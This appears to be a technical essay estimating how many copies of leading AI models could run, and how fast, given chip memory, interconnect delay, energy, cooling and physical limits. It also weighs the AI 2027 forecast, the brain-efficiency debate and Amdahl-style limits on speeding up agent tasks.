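The best guide for the most capable models is a forecast that Epoch AI published in October 2026. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) starts from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. It converts the memory shipped from 2025 to 2027 into a number of GB300s and multiplies by the number of agents each can run, which gives 1.9 billion simultaneous agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the leading models, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives 33 to 171 million. If the 1.9 billion figure is based on AgentPerf's rate of 57.5 agents per chip, the supply is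 about 33 million GB300s, and each can run only one to five agents on a leading model.

| Basis for the estimate | Copies on 870,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic alone, fully used, with 100 billion weights per token and 50 tokens per second | 87 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, if all the chips were GB300s | 20 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, if all were H200s | 1.2 million |
| A leading model, if all were GB300s | 350,000 to 1.8 million |

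OpenAI's fleet mixed chip generations, which lowers the last figure. A few hundred thousand copies of a leading model is a reasonable estimate for the end of 2025, and a million is possible. The true number could be higher if Epoch derived its rate for leading models from prices, which include the seller's profit. Either way, it is around a hundred times smaller than the figure in the first row.

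By late 2026 the number of copies should be several times larger, probably between one and five million. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that worldwide capacity grows 3.3 times a year, and newer chips run more copies for the same amount of arithmetic.

But most of those copies work for customers. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them, so a company would lose revenue by moving chips to its own research. In Dean's forecast, the leading company uses 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers. It needs far more for their experiments, because researchers who cannot test their ideas are of little use. Six per cent of OpenAI's capacity at the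 end of 2025 was about 105,000 H100-equivalents, an eighth of the capacity it used for serving customers.

### AI 2027's choice between number and speed

Dean gives the clearest account of how an AI company might trade copies for speed. It is based on an imagined chip that the leading company designs for itself in 2027. The chip has as much silicon as 60 H100s and does 100 times the arithmetic of one H100. It has 17.8 terabytes of memory and reads 720 terabytes per second. It runs a model with 10 trillion weights at 4 bits each, which take up 5 terabytes.

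At one extreme, each chip runs the model separately for as many copies as fit in its memory. Dean sets aside 1.8 terabytes per chip for other purposes, which leaves 11 terabytes for caches, enough for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens of text each. Each pass reads 16 terabytes of weights and caches, so at 720 terabytes per second, each copy generates 45 tokens per second. A thousand chips run 440,000 copies at that speed.

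At the other extreme, ten chips share each set of weights and serve only ten copies, so the thousand chips run 1,000 copies in total. Each pass reads 5.3 terabytes at a combined 7,200 terabytes per second, which gives about 1,350 tokens per second for each copy.

| | Many copies | Fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Copies on 1,000 chips | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per second per copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Tokens per second in total | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |

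Each copy runs 30 times as fast, but the company can run only 1/440 as many copies, so its total output falls to about a fifteenth of what it was.

The forecast of 440,000 copies depends on each copy's cache fitting in 25 gigabytes, which is 11 terabytes divided among 440 copies. The model has 250 layers and is 50,000 numbers wide, and the original form of attention stores two lists of that width per layer for every token. At half a byte per number, a cache for 20,000 tokens would take 2 × 250 × 50,000 × 20,000 × 0.5 bytes, or 250 gigabytes. The forecast therefore relies on an unstated tenfold reduction in cache size, which is reasonable given the eightfold reduction in Llama 3 70B.

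The assumed text length of 20,000 tokens looks less safe, because that was a modest amount for an agent by 2026. At 128,000 tokens, each cache would take 160 gigabytes and the thousand chips would hold about 69,000 copies. At a million tokens, they would hold about 8,800, still at 45 tokens per second.

Dean's calculation also leaves out the time needed for arithmetic, which matters here. If every token uses all 10 trillion weights, one pass for 440 copies takes 8.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP. At 100 times an H100's 16-bit rate, that would take 88 milliseconds, four times as long as reading, so each copy would run at 11 tokens per second. Some chips can do 4-bit arithmetic up to four times as fast as 16-bit, which would just bring the arithmetic time down to the reading time if none of the chip's arithmetic capacity were wasted. A mixture of experts would reduce the arithmetic time further, because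 each token uses only some of the weights.

### Testing the fast copies

The 1,350 tokens per second assume that messages between the ten chips take no time. Erdil's formula for message delay shows how much this matters. With 250 layers, four all-reduces per layer, ten chips and a hop time of one microsecond, the messages take

250 × 4 × 1 microsecond × 2(√10 − 1) = 4.32 milliseconds

Reading takes 0.74 milliseconds and the messages take 4.32, for a total of 5.06 milliseconds per token. That is about 200 tokens per second, less than a sixth of the forecast. With a hop time of 0.1 microseconds, the messages take 0.43 milliseconds and the speed is about 855 tokens per second.

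The table adds other delays. The 2.4 microseconds is close to the shortest time that Shen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues measured for a small all-reduce on Nvidia's chips. LIMINAL, the idealised model from Davies and colleagues, assumes three synchronisations per layer, each taking 0.2 microseconds.

| Assumed delay | Messages (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,350 |
| LIMINAL's assumptions | 0.15 | 1,130 |
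| Ring, 0.1-microsecond hops | 0.43 | 855 |
| Two 2.4-microsecond all-reduces per layer | 1.2 | 520 |
| Four 2.4-microsecond all-reduces per layer | 2.4 | 320 |
| Ring, 1-microsecond hops | 4.32 | 200 |

With delays like those measured in 2026, the fast copies would run at 320 to 520 tokens per second. They would reach 667 tokens per second, AI 2027's "50 times human speed", only if the hop time in the ring fell to about 0.18 microseconds.

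As before, the ring formula leaves out switches and overlapped reading, which would shorten the delay, and kernel launches and limited network capacity, which would lengthen it. It also leaves out delays inside each chip. An H100's silicon is about as large as manufacturers can make in one piece, so a "chip" with 60 times that area would have to be a whole wafer or dozens of pieces joined together, and signals would take time to cross it.

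If hops do take a microsecond, running the whole model on each chip is better than sharing it among ten. Each chip could run ten copies without sending messages to other chips, so a thousand chips would run 10,000 copies at about 136 tokens per second each. Sharing the model among groups of ten chips would raise each copy's speed by less than 50% and cut the number of copies to 1,000.

Dean expects the company to choose a point between the extremes. The forecast for early 2027 is 300,000 copies running at an average of 230 tokens per second on 4,000 of the imagined chips. The chips have enough bandwidth for this if each group of four shares a set of weights and serves 300 copies. Each pass then reads 12.5 terabytes in 4.3 milliseconds. One-microsecond hops would add 2 milliseconds and lower the speed to about 160 tokens per second. Delay reduces speed much less here than at the fast extreme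 because fewer chips share the model and each has more to read.

By late 2026 customers could already buy that speed from GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, which ran at up to 300 tokens per second. The forecast was about right on the speed of a single copy, but it also predicted 300,000 copies running at that speed on 6% of one company's computing power. Judging by OpenAI's prices, 300,000 Ultrafast copies would need as many chips as about 11 million standard copies, more than twice the top of the range estimated above for OpenAI's service to customers. The forecast depends on its imagined chip being far better suited to running models than the chips in use in 2026.

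Dean expected a Cerebras wafer of 2027 or 2028 to read 34,000 terabytes per second and hold 72 gigabytes. The wafer that Cerebras introduced in 2026 already exceeds the expected speed, at 43,000 terabytes per second, but still holds only 44 gigabytes.

The forecast is also inconsistent about the end of 2027. Its table lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, while its summary gives about a million copies at 50 times human speed. The summary's figures imply 2.6 times as many tokens per second in total.

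### Throughput lost to human impatience

Companies built their serving software to respond quickly to human users. A chat service typically aims to show the first word within half a second to two seconds, and then to produce a token every 50 to 100 milliseconds. An automated researcher doesn't benefit from a quick first word if it delays the whole task. In *Human-less LLM Serving*, Lian, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much these targets reduce throughput.

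The loss arises when a new request with a long prompt joins a busy batch. If the chips process the whole prompt at once, the other copies must pause. The software therefore cuts the prompt into chunks and lets the other copies generate tokens between chunks. Smaller chunks mean shorter pauses, but the chips must read the model's weights again for each chunk.

Lian and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H20 chips. They replayed 1,000 recorded agent sessions of ten rounds each and removed the gaps between rounds, so each session sent its next request as soon as the previous one finished. The table compares the smallest chunk size, 512 tokens, with no chunking.

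| Text length (tokens) | Tokens per second, smallest chunks | Tokens per second, no chunks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 5,440 | 6,400 | 15% |
| 32,000 | 3,490 | 5,820 | 40% |
| 64,000 | 2,050 | 5,130 | 60% |

Few operators would choose such small chunks for long texts. With 8,192-token chunks, which the paper treats as the usual production setting, the system generated 4,260 tokens per second at the longest text length, so removing the limit would add 20%. When requests arrived at the pace of human users, removing the limit added only about 2%, because the chips had spare capacity.

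The researchers also built a prototype without the limits, which generated only 5.3% more tokens than SGLang, a widely used serving program. They base their claim that strict targets waste 60 to 93% of throughput mainly on other people's benchmarks and on settings much tighter than normal. They acknowledge that their test maximises the load, and that agents with more reusable text in their caches would lose less throughput to the limits. A company that switched its copies from serving people to unattended research could probably regain 5 to 20% by dropping the limits. OpenAI's discounts for customers who can wait suggest that it might gain more by scheduling work for quiet hours.

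Even without latency limits, throughput stopped rising at 128 simultaneous sessions. By then, each session was generating about 40 tokens per second, and the caches had filled the memory.

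## Energy, heat and signal delay

Memory limits how many copies a given set of chips can run, but a company can buy more chips. It then needs electricity to run them and a way to remove the heat, because nearly all the power a data centre uses becomes heat.

### Power per chip and per copy

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, equivalent to 1.74 million H100s. That is about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, with a range of 0.9 to 1.5 because the number of chips is uncertain. The same calculation gives 1.9 kilowatts for two years earlier, so newer chips have lowered the figure quickly. Epoch AI worked out the number of chips largely from the power, so the result is not an independent measurement. An actual H100 uses up to 700 watts. A 2024 Epoch AI forecast put peak demand per H100 at 1,700 watts, including a share of the servers, network,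 cooling and power distribution.

A copy is not tied to one chip, so its power has to come from another calculation:

power of one copy = energy per token × tokens per second

One joule per second is one watt, so a copy that uses 2 joules per token and generates 50 tokens per second draws 100 watts.

Researchers can measure the energy per token for open models. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, tested 46 models on H100s and the newer B200s. Qwen3 235B, a mixture-of-experts model, used about 0.4 joules per token on four B200s with large batches. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, found roughly 3 joules per token for a version of the same model on eight H100s, including the energy for reading prompts. They also ran several models with only one copy at a time.

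These measurements cover only the chips. Yang and Armour cite a Google study in which total energy use, including host computers, idle machines and cooling, was about 1.7 times that of the active chips. The last column of the table applies that factor.

| Model and hardware | Joules per token | Tokens per second | Chips only | With overheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, large batches, B200s | 0.4 | 50 | 20 W | 34 W |
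| Qwen3 235B, large batches, H100s | 3 | 50 | 150 W | 255 W |
| Mixture of experts using 12 billion weights per token, alone on eight H100s | 9.8 | about 180 | 1.8 kW | 3 kW |
| Model using all 70 billion weights, alone on eight H100s | 33 | about 97 | 3.2 kW | 5.4 kW |

The developers of the leading models don't publish energy per token, but the power each copy needs can be roughly estimated. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 870,000 H100 chips, or 0.95 gigawatts, to serve customers at the end of 2025. If those chips could run between 350,000 and 1.8 million copies of a leading model, as estimated above, each copy needed 0.5 to 2.7 kilowatts.

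The other calculation uses eight weeks of the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather's logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His article *The real energy use of agentic AI*, in The Climate Brink, estimates that his agents used 170 kilowatt-hours to process 3.2 billion tokens, with a range from 70 to 330. Only about 0.4% of the tokens were new output, and nearly all the rest were text the agents were rereading. Dividing the electricity by the output alone gives about 48 joules per token written, so a copy writing 50 tokens per second would draw about 2.4 kilowatts.

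Neither calculation is strong. The first depends on the number of copies, which is uncertain, and the second converts tokens into energy using factors that other people inferred, in some cases from prices. But they use different evidence and give similar results, so one to three kilowatts seems a fair guess for a copy of a leading model running at standard speed.

### Why faster copies use more energy per token

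A chip draws part of its power even when it is idle. Chung and colleagues call this static power, and it is the main reason small batches waste energy. A chip that serves one copy spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, but it draws static power throughout. When Yang and Armour cut the load on eight H100s to a single copy, throughput fell 11-fold but power fell only 1.5-fold. Energy per token rose 6.6 times on average, ranging from 2.9 to 18.5 times in individual cases. Chung and colleagues found a three- to fivefold difference between small and large batches.

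Spreading a model over more chips has a similar effect. At a fixed batch size, adding B200s raised the energy per token in every case Chung and colleagues tested, because each chip had less to do and communication between chips took time. Models that barely fit in memory are an exception, because adding chips makes room for a larger batch. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, one H100 had room for a batch of only 64, while two H100s could handle a batch of 2,048 and used 68% less energy per token.

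Long texts reduce the savings from batching. In runs of up to 128,000 tokens, Yang and Armour found that the last tokens took 2 to 4.9 times as much energy as the first 8,000. By then fewer copies fitted in memory, yet the chips still drew 78 to 94% of their initial power. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, report an even sharper drop in savings. Serving 16 requests together cut energy per token 6.3-fold when the context was 512 tokens long, but only 1.2-fold at 4,000 tokens. However, the model wrote only ten tokens per request in that test, so most of the energy went into reading the prompts, where batching helps least.

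Energy per token rises steeply at the highest speeds. In one configuration in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed per user from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's throughput from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. If the chip's power stayed the same, each token would take about 30 times as much energy. Power probably falls somewhat, so 20 times may be closer.

SemiAnalysis also tested TileRT, software that avoids most of the launch overhead by running a whole model as one continuous program. TileRT ran GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model, at 340 to 494 tokens per second on eight B200s, but the server could handle only one request at a time. If each B200 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, and each H100-equivalent needs 1.1 kilowatts, the operator has to reserve about 22 kilowatts for that one copy. The copy would actually draw less, because chips serving a single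 copy don't run at full power.

### Electricity and cooling by 2030

AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). If the trend continues, AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 gigawatts by 2030, compared with the 120 gigawatts that all of American industry averaged in 2025. A supply of 100 gigawatts would run 50 million copies of today's leading models at 2 kilowatts each, or about 4.5 million fast copies at 22 kilowatts each. Better chips and software should raise both numbers by 2030, but serving customers and running experiments will use most of the power.

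Whether the grid can supply that much is less certain. In 2024, Epoch AI forecast about 30 gigawatts for American AI data centres in 2030, based on how fast utilities and builders planned to expand. It found that recent power stations above 3 gigawatts had taken about five years to build. Ostrovsky thinks supply will probably keep up. Gas turbines are quick to install, and xAI used them to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into service in 122 days. The grid also has spare capacity outside peak hours. If data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, all at peak times, existing grids could serve another 76 gigawatts. Few operators do this yet, because it means leaving expensive chips idle.

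Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Ostrovsky expects the biggest training runs to need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade. The largest American power station produces about 7 gigawatts, so developers may have to spread a single run across several sites.

The time needed to build power stations is a bigger obstacle than the price of electricity. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculated that an H100 running at full power for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity, a tenth of its purchase price. A company that can afford the chips can therefore afford to pay well above the usual rate for power. But in a takeoff lasting months, the available electricity would be little more than what was connected or under construction at the start.

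Cooling limits how tightly an operator can pack the chips more than it limits their number. In a modern data centre, liquid flows through metal plates attached to the chips and passes its heat to water, which releases it outdoors. A litre of water absorbs about 4.2 kilojoules for each degree it warms. A rack that draws 130 kilowatts, such as one of the Cerebras systems described earlier, therefore needs about 3 litres per second if the water warms by 10 degrees, which is well within ordinary engineering. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast assumes that cooling and power distribution together add about 20% to the power consumption of an AI data centre. But placing chips closer together to shorten signal delay concentrates their heat, so faster machines are harder to cool.

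### Comparison with the brain

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. At AI 2027's rate of 800 tokens per minute, it uses 1.5 joules per token. A copy of Qwen3 235B working at the same pace would draw about 9 watts on B200s and 68 watts on H100s, including overheads. A leading model that uses 48 joules per written token would draw 640 watts. A brain therefore uses less energy per token than the best models and roughly as much as some weaker ones.

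The comparison assumes that a token stands for the same amount of thought in both cases, although Qwen3 can't do a researcher's job. It counts all the energy the brain uses, including for sight, movement and keeping the body alive, while the model only writes. It leaves out the energy used by the rest of the body, which brings a resting person's total to about 100 watts, and the energy used to make the chips and train the model. The low figures for Qwen3 also depend on large batches, which have no equivalent in the brain.

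### Landauer's principle and the cost of moving data

Physics sets a floor under the energy that ordinary computing needs. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0 in either case. The device has half as many possible states, so its entropy has fallen by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, and they gain it as heat. At 300 kelvins, about room temperature, the minimum is

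1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules

A practical device needs more energy than Landauer's limit of kT ln 2, because heat can flip its bits at random. The chance that a thermal fluctuation pushes a bit over an energy barrier of height E is roughly e<sup>−E/kT</sup>. That chance is one half for a barrier of kT ln 2, which makes the memory useless, and about 4 × 10<sup>−18</sup> for a barrier of 40 kT. Ho and colleagues therefore put the minimum energy for switching a transistor at 3 × 10<sup>−20</sup> to 10<sup>−18</sup> joules, about 10 to 350 times Landauer's limit.

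Present chips use far more energy than the Landauer minimum, mostly to move data. A wire on a chip stores charge, so each change in its voltage loses about ½CV² of energy, where C is the wire's capacitance and V the voltage. Capacitance is close to 2 picofarads per centimetre of wire and has hardly changed in two decades. Sending a signal along one centimetre of wire at 0.7 volts therefore takes about 5 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules, 170 million times the Landauer minimum. Shrinking the transistors doesn't reduce this loss unless the wires also get shorter.

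The table is based on typical costs that Ho and colleagues collected.

| Operation | Energy (joules) | Multiple of kT ln 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 1.5 × 10<sup>−13</sup> | 50 million |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 6 × 10<sup>−13</sup> | 200 million |
| Reading one bit from external memory | 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> | 1.7 billion |

These costs explain much of the gap between a copy running alone and one in a batch. A pass through a 70-billion-parameter model reads 1.12 trillion bits of weights, which takes about 5.6 joules, and performs 140 billion arithmetic operations, which take 0.02 joules. If 100 copies share the reading, it takes 0.056 joules per copy. Yang and Armour measured 33 joules per token for a copy of such a model running alone, so reading the weights accounts for only a sixth of the total. Static power during the long waits probably makes up much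 of the rest.

### How much better conventional chips can get

Ho and colleagues estimated how far engineers can improve chips that work on today's principles. Their model adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

They assumed an ideal chip might switch 30 to 3,000 transistors per 4-bit operation, with 12.5 to 190 nanometres of wire per transistor and a supply of 0.1 to 0.6 volts. They drew values at random from these ranges many times and got a typical limit of 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> 4-bit operations per joule. To compare this with an H100, they assumed energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The limit is then 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> 16-bit operations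 per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>, which leaves room for about a 200-fold improvement.

One standard deviation on the 200-fold estimate is a factor of five either way, so anything from 40-fold to 1,000-fold is plausible. The estimate is meant as an upper bound, so it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic units. Decode consists mainly of reading memory, so the energy per token could fall by much less than 200-fold even if arithmetic reached the limit. Designers would also have to bring the memory much closer to the processors to get the full reduction.

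Chips have achieved less of the 200-fold gain since 2023 than it might appear. The Climate Brink calculates that Nvidia's B300 uses about a quarter as much energy per operation as an H100, with each chip at its lowest precision. But that precision is 4 bits for the B300 and 8 for the H100. Under the square rule that Ho and colleagues use, halving the number of bits cuts the energy to a quarter, which would account for the whole saving. If efficiency keeps doubling about every two years, as it has over the past decade, a 200-fold gain would take 15 years.

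Software improvements can also lower the energy needed for a given piece of work, and no physical limit on these savings is in sight. Google reported that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in one year, through better models and software as well as hardware. A Microsoft study, *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025), projects a further 8- to 20-fold saving from known improvements to models, serving software and chips.

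### Reversible computing

Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle use less energy. Ordinary logic erases information constantly. An AND gate takes two bits and returns one, and nobody can recover the inputs from an output of 0. Reversible logic keeps enough extra bits to run each step backwards. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can work this way. The machine records every intermediate result as it computes the answer, copies the answer, then runs in reverse, undoing the record instead of erasing it.

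Reversible circuits also have to avoid losing the charge on their wires, and for that they have to run slowly. Switching a wire abruptly loses ½CV². Raising its voltage gradually over a time τ loses only about

(RC/τ) × CV²

where R is the resistance and τ is much longer than RC. Taking ten times as long loses a tenth as much energy per operation. The device also performs a tenth as many operations per second, so its power falls to a hundredth. The same electricity could then supply a hundred of these slow devices, which together would do ten times the work of one fast device.

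Reversible computing would therefore favour large numbers of slow copies. It could greatly increase the total labour from a fixed power supply, but that tenfold gain would require a hundred times as many devices, and serial work would take ten times as long. Ho and colleagues leave it out of their estimate because the devices would have to be substantially redesigned. Leakage, the current that escapes even from an idle transistor, also limits how slowly a circuit can usefully run.

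### Is the brain already near the limit?

Some writers have used these limits to argue against a very fast takeoff. In Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, a long post on the forum LessWrong, the claim is that the brain is close to the best that physics allows. As the post's defenders and critics summarised it in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, this covers speed, energy efficiency and memory bandwidth together, so that no design could improve on one without giving up some of another. The argument about takeoff then has three steps:

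1. A very fast takeoff needs large efficiency gains to be available once AI reaches human level.
2. If the brain is near the physical limit, building hardware as efficient as a brain will already have used up most of the possible gains.
3. Little would then remain for an intelligence explosion to exploit, so takeoff would be slower.

Cannell was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of fast takeoff, who had estimated that the brain is about a million times less energy-efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. A simple calculation gives a similar number. If the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 20 watts, each takes 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> joules, or about 7 million times kT ln 2, the minimum energy for erasing one bit. Cannell replied that a brain operation should not be compared with a single bit erasure. A synapse, the junction between two nerve cells,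 performs something like an analogue multiplication, which needs far more energy than flipping one bit. Erasing a bit reliably also takes many times the minimum energy, about 50 times by Cannell's estimate. And most of the energy goes to sending signals along wires or nerve fibres.

The figures from Ho and colleagues show that the point about wires is sound for present chips. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes the rest of the thermodynamic case. The factor of 50 is especially open to doubt. A reliable bit does need a high energy barrier, and present chips waste that energy, but a device could in principle recover most of it by lowering the barrier before erasing the bit and raising it again afterwards.

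The estimate by Ho and colleagues is also evidence against Cannell's view. At their limit of 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule, a chip would use about a hundredth of the brain's energy per operation. They chose 4-bit arithmetic partly because it matches estimates of the brain's precision. But the number of operations the brain performs is a guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Their limit also ignores long-distance wiring, which Cannell thinks uses the most energy, so a hundredfold advantage is possible but far from established.

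Other respondents accept that the brain may be efficient but deny that this slows takeoff. The brain had to evolve so that a body could feed, cool and carry it, but a data centre has none of those constraints. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* expected software to match the brain's abilities before hardware matched its efficiency. That seems the most damaging objection, because companies already run large numbers of copies of leading models, even though each copy draws around a hundred times as much power as a brain. In a discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, one participant calculated that the world's electricity, then under 5 terawatts, could run 250 million human-level AIs at 20 kilowatts each, and thought that the supply of chips would run out long before the power did.

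Cannell's argument therefore applies mainly to a takeoff driven by better hardware. If it is right, better chips can't multiply AI labour a millionfold on the same electricity. It does not rule out large gains from better algorithms on existing chips. Cannell also considered it a reason to expect human-level AI sooner, since a brain near the limit can't be doing much more computation than a modern AI chip.

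### Light and fast minds

Signal speed sets another physical limit. Light travels 30 centimetres per nanosecond in a vacuum and about two thirds as fast in optical fibre, where it takes 5 microseconds to cover a kilometre. Within a city, these delays are too short for people to notice, but they matter more to a mind that runs faster.

A person takes somewhat more than 100 milliseconds to react to a simple event. If a mind running a million times faster had to react within 100 milliseconds of its own time, it would have 100 nanoseconds by an outside clock. Light travels 30 metres in that time, so the signals that must follow one another to produce the reaction could cover at most 30 metres in total.

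| Speed-up | Time for the reaction | Signal path in vacuum | Signal path in fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 ms | 30,000 km | 20,000 km |
| 50 | 2 ms | 600 km | 400 km |
| 1,000 | 100 µs | 30 km | 20 km |
| 1,000,000 | 100 ns | 30 m | 20 m |

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses how signal speed limits the size of a mind. Nerve fibres carry signals at no more than about 120 metres per second, so a brain can't be much larger than ours and still work as one unit, while a computer using light could be enormous. But to a mind sped up a million times, a message to the other side of the world would seem to take as long as a flight there seems to us, because light is about a million times faster than a jet plane. Bostrom therefore expects fast minds that work together to run in the same building.

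Anders Sandberg's *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999) examined much larger machines, computers the size of planets. The important quantity in such a machine is the time a signal takes to cross it relative to the time one basic operation takes. Light takes 42 milliseconds to travel the diameter of the Earth, long enough for a processor that completes an operation every nanosecond to perform 42 million of them. The parts of a planet-sized computer would therefore have to do most of their work separately, and would behave more like a society than a single mind.

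In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson applies the same reasoning to an imagined economy of brain emulations, or ems, which typically run about a thousand times faster than people. By the table's figures, two ems within 15 kilometres of each other could exchange a question and an answer without a noticeable pause. Hanson expects ems to crowd into a few dense cities, which would need elaborate cooling. An em with a physical body would want a small one, because its limbs would have to move fast enough to match its thoughts. A body suited to that speed would be about two millimetres tall.

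### Signal delay in a language model

In a language model with 100 layers that generates 1,000 tokens per second, each layer has 10 microseconds to run, enough time for light to travel 2 kilometres through fibre. Chips that share a model usually sit within a few metres of each other. A signal takes 10 nanoseconds to cross two metres of cable, while the fastest all-reduces that Shen and colleagues measured took about 2.4 microseconds. Travel time is therefore less than half a percent of the delay. The rest comes from switches, communication protocols and the chips' own circuits, all of which engineers can still improve. Even 100 metres of fibre, enough to cross a large building, would add half a microsecond per message.

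Between distant sites, the speed of light becomes the main limit. The table shows how fast one copy of this 100-layer model could run if its chips were split between two sites and the only delay were the signal's travel time through the fibre. In one arrangement, each site holds half the layers, so the signal crosses once in each direction for every token. In the other, every layer is split between the sites, which must exchange results once per layer.

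| Distance | One-way delay | Tokens per second, half the layers at each site | Tokens per second, every layer shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.5 µs | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| 10 km | 50 µs | 10,000 | 200 |
| 100 km | 500 µs | 1,000 | 20 |
| 1,000 km | 5 ms | 100 | 2 |

An operator has little reason to split a copy in this way, since even very large models fit inside one building. Distance then affects only the messages between copies. If two copies are 10,000 kilometres apart, a question and its answer take at least 100 milliseconds in total to travel through the fibre. A copy running at 1,000 tokens per second could write 100 tokens in that time, which at AI 2027's rate equals seven or eight seconds of human thought. A team of copies could easily work around this delay.

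At a million times human speed, the model's own computation would be too slow well before messages between copies became a problem. The model would have to generate about 13 million tokens per second, or one every 75 nanoseconds, which leaves 0.75 nanoseconds for each of its 100 layers. An H100's clock ticks 1.83 billion times per second, and Ho and colleagues note that light travels just 16 centimetres between ticks. Each layer would have less than one and a half ticks to read its weights, multiply by several large matrices and combine the results. That speed would require a design with far fewer sequential steps than any current language model.

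## How much faster generation shortens whole tasks

An AI agent works in a loop. It thinks, calls a tool such as a compiler or a web search, waits for the result, reads it and thinks again. When OpenAI's Codex fixes a bug, it searches the program for relevant files, reads them, edits them and runs tests. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) reports that this takes dozens of rounds of the loop. Faster decoding shortens the thinking but not the time spent waiting for compilation, web requests, experiments, laboratory work or a colleague's review.

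Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TomasuLLM*, write the time for a task as approximately

time = sum over all rounds of (model time + slowest tool call)

An agent can run several tool calls in parallel within a round, so the slowest call determines how long the round spends on tools. It can't start the next round's calls early because it hasn't yet decided what they are.

Only part of the model time is spent writing. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 43 developers who used Codex and Claude Code in their daily work. A median round with Codex produced 184 tokens at about 61 tokens per second, which takes 3 seconds. Before the first token appeared, the request spent roughly 3.1 seconds travelling, queuing and going through the model's reading phase. Writing 14 times faster would cut such a round from 6.1 seconds to 3.3, making it less than twice as fast.

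### The GDPval test

The best measurement of a whole task at two speeds comes from Cerebras, whose wafers run GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast at up to 14 times standard speed. Cerebras reports that Ultrafast finished tasks in GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, 5.6 times faster than the standard version, with no loss of quality. Both versions ran in Codex with the same reasoning setting.

Amdahl's law then gives the share of the original time, u, that faster generation left untouched:

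1 / (u + (1 − u)/14) = 5.6

Inverting both sides and multiplying by 14 gives 14u + 1 − u = 2.5, so u = 1.5/13, or about 11.5%. Even instant generation could not have sped up these tasks by more than a factor of 1/0.115, or about 8.7.

Cerebras, which sells the hardware, ran this test itself, and its figure of 14 times standard speed is a peak rate. If the model averaged 10 times standard speed during the test, faster generation left 8.7% of the original task time untouched, which limits the speedup of the whole task to 11.5 times. If it averaged 7 times, the untouched share was only 4% and the limit is 24 times. The untouched share was therefore at most 11.5%, its value at the peak rate, unless the faster version wrote more text or made more tool calls. GDPval is also a favourable case, since much of the work is writing documents.

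Cerebras's comparison on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, can't support the same calculation because it used different models running in different agent software. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast finished the exam in 11 hours and 11 minutes, and Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, about seven times as long. One model may write more tokens per question or use tools more often, and either would change the total time even at the same generation speed. The calculation requires a run of GPT-5.6 Sol at standard speed.

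### Where agents' time goes

In 2026, several teams measured how agents' time divides between the model and its tools, and the split varied widely with the kind of work. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran Claude Code with two open models on five benchmarks and found that the model took most of the time. The tools' share was highest, at 28.7%, on a benchmark with many web searches. Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *SPORK*, found that tools took 16% of the time on tasks with database tools and 37% on difficult web research.

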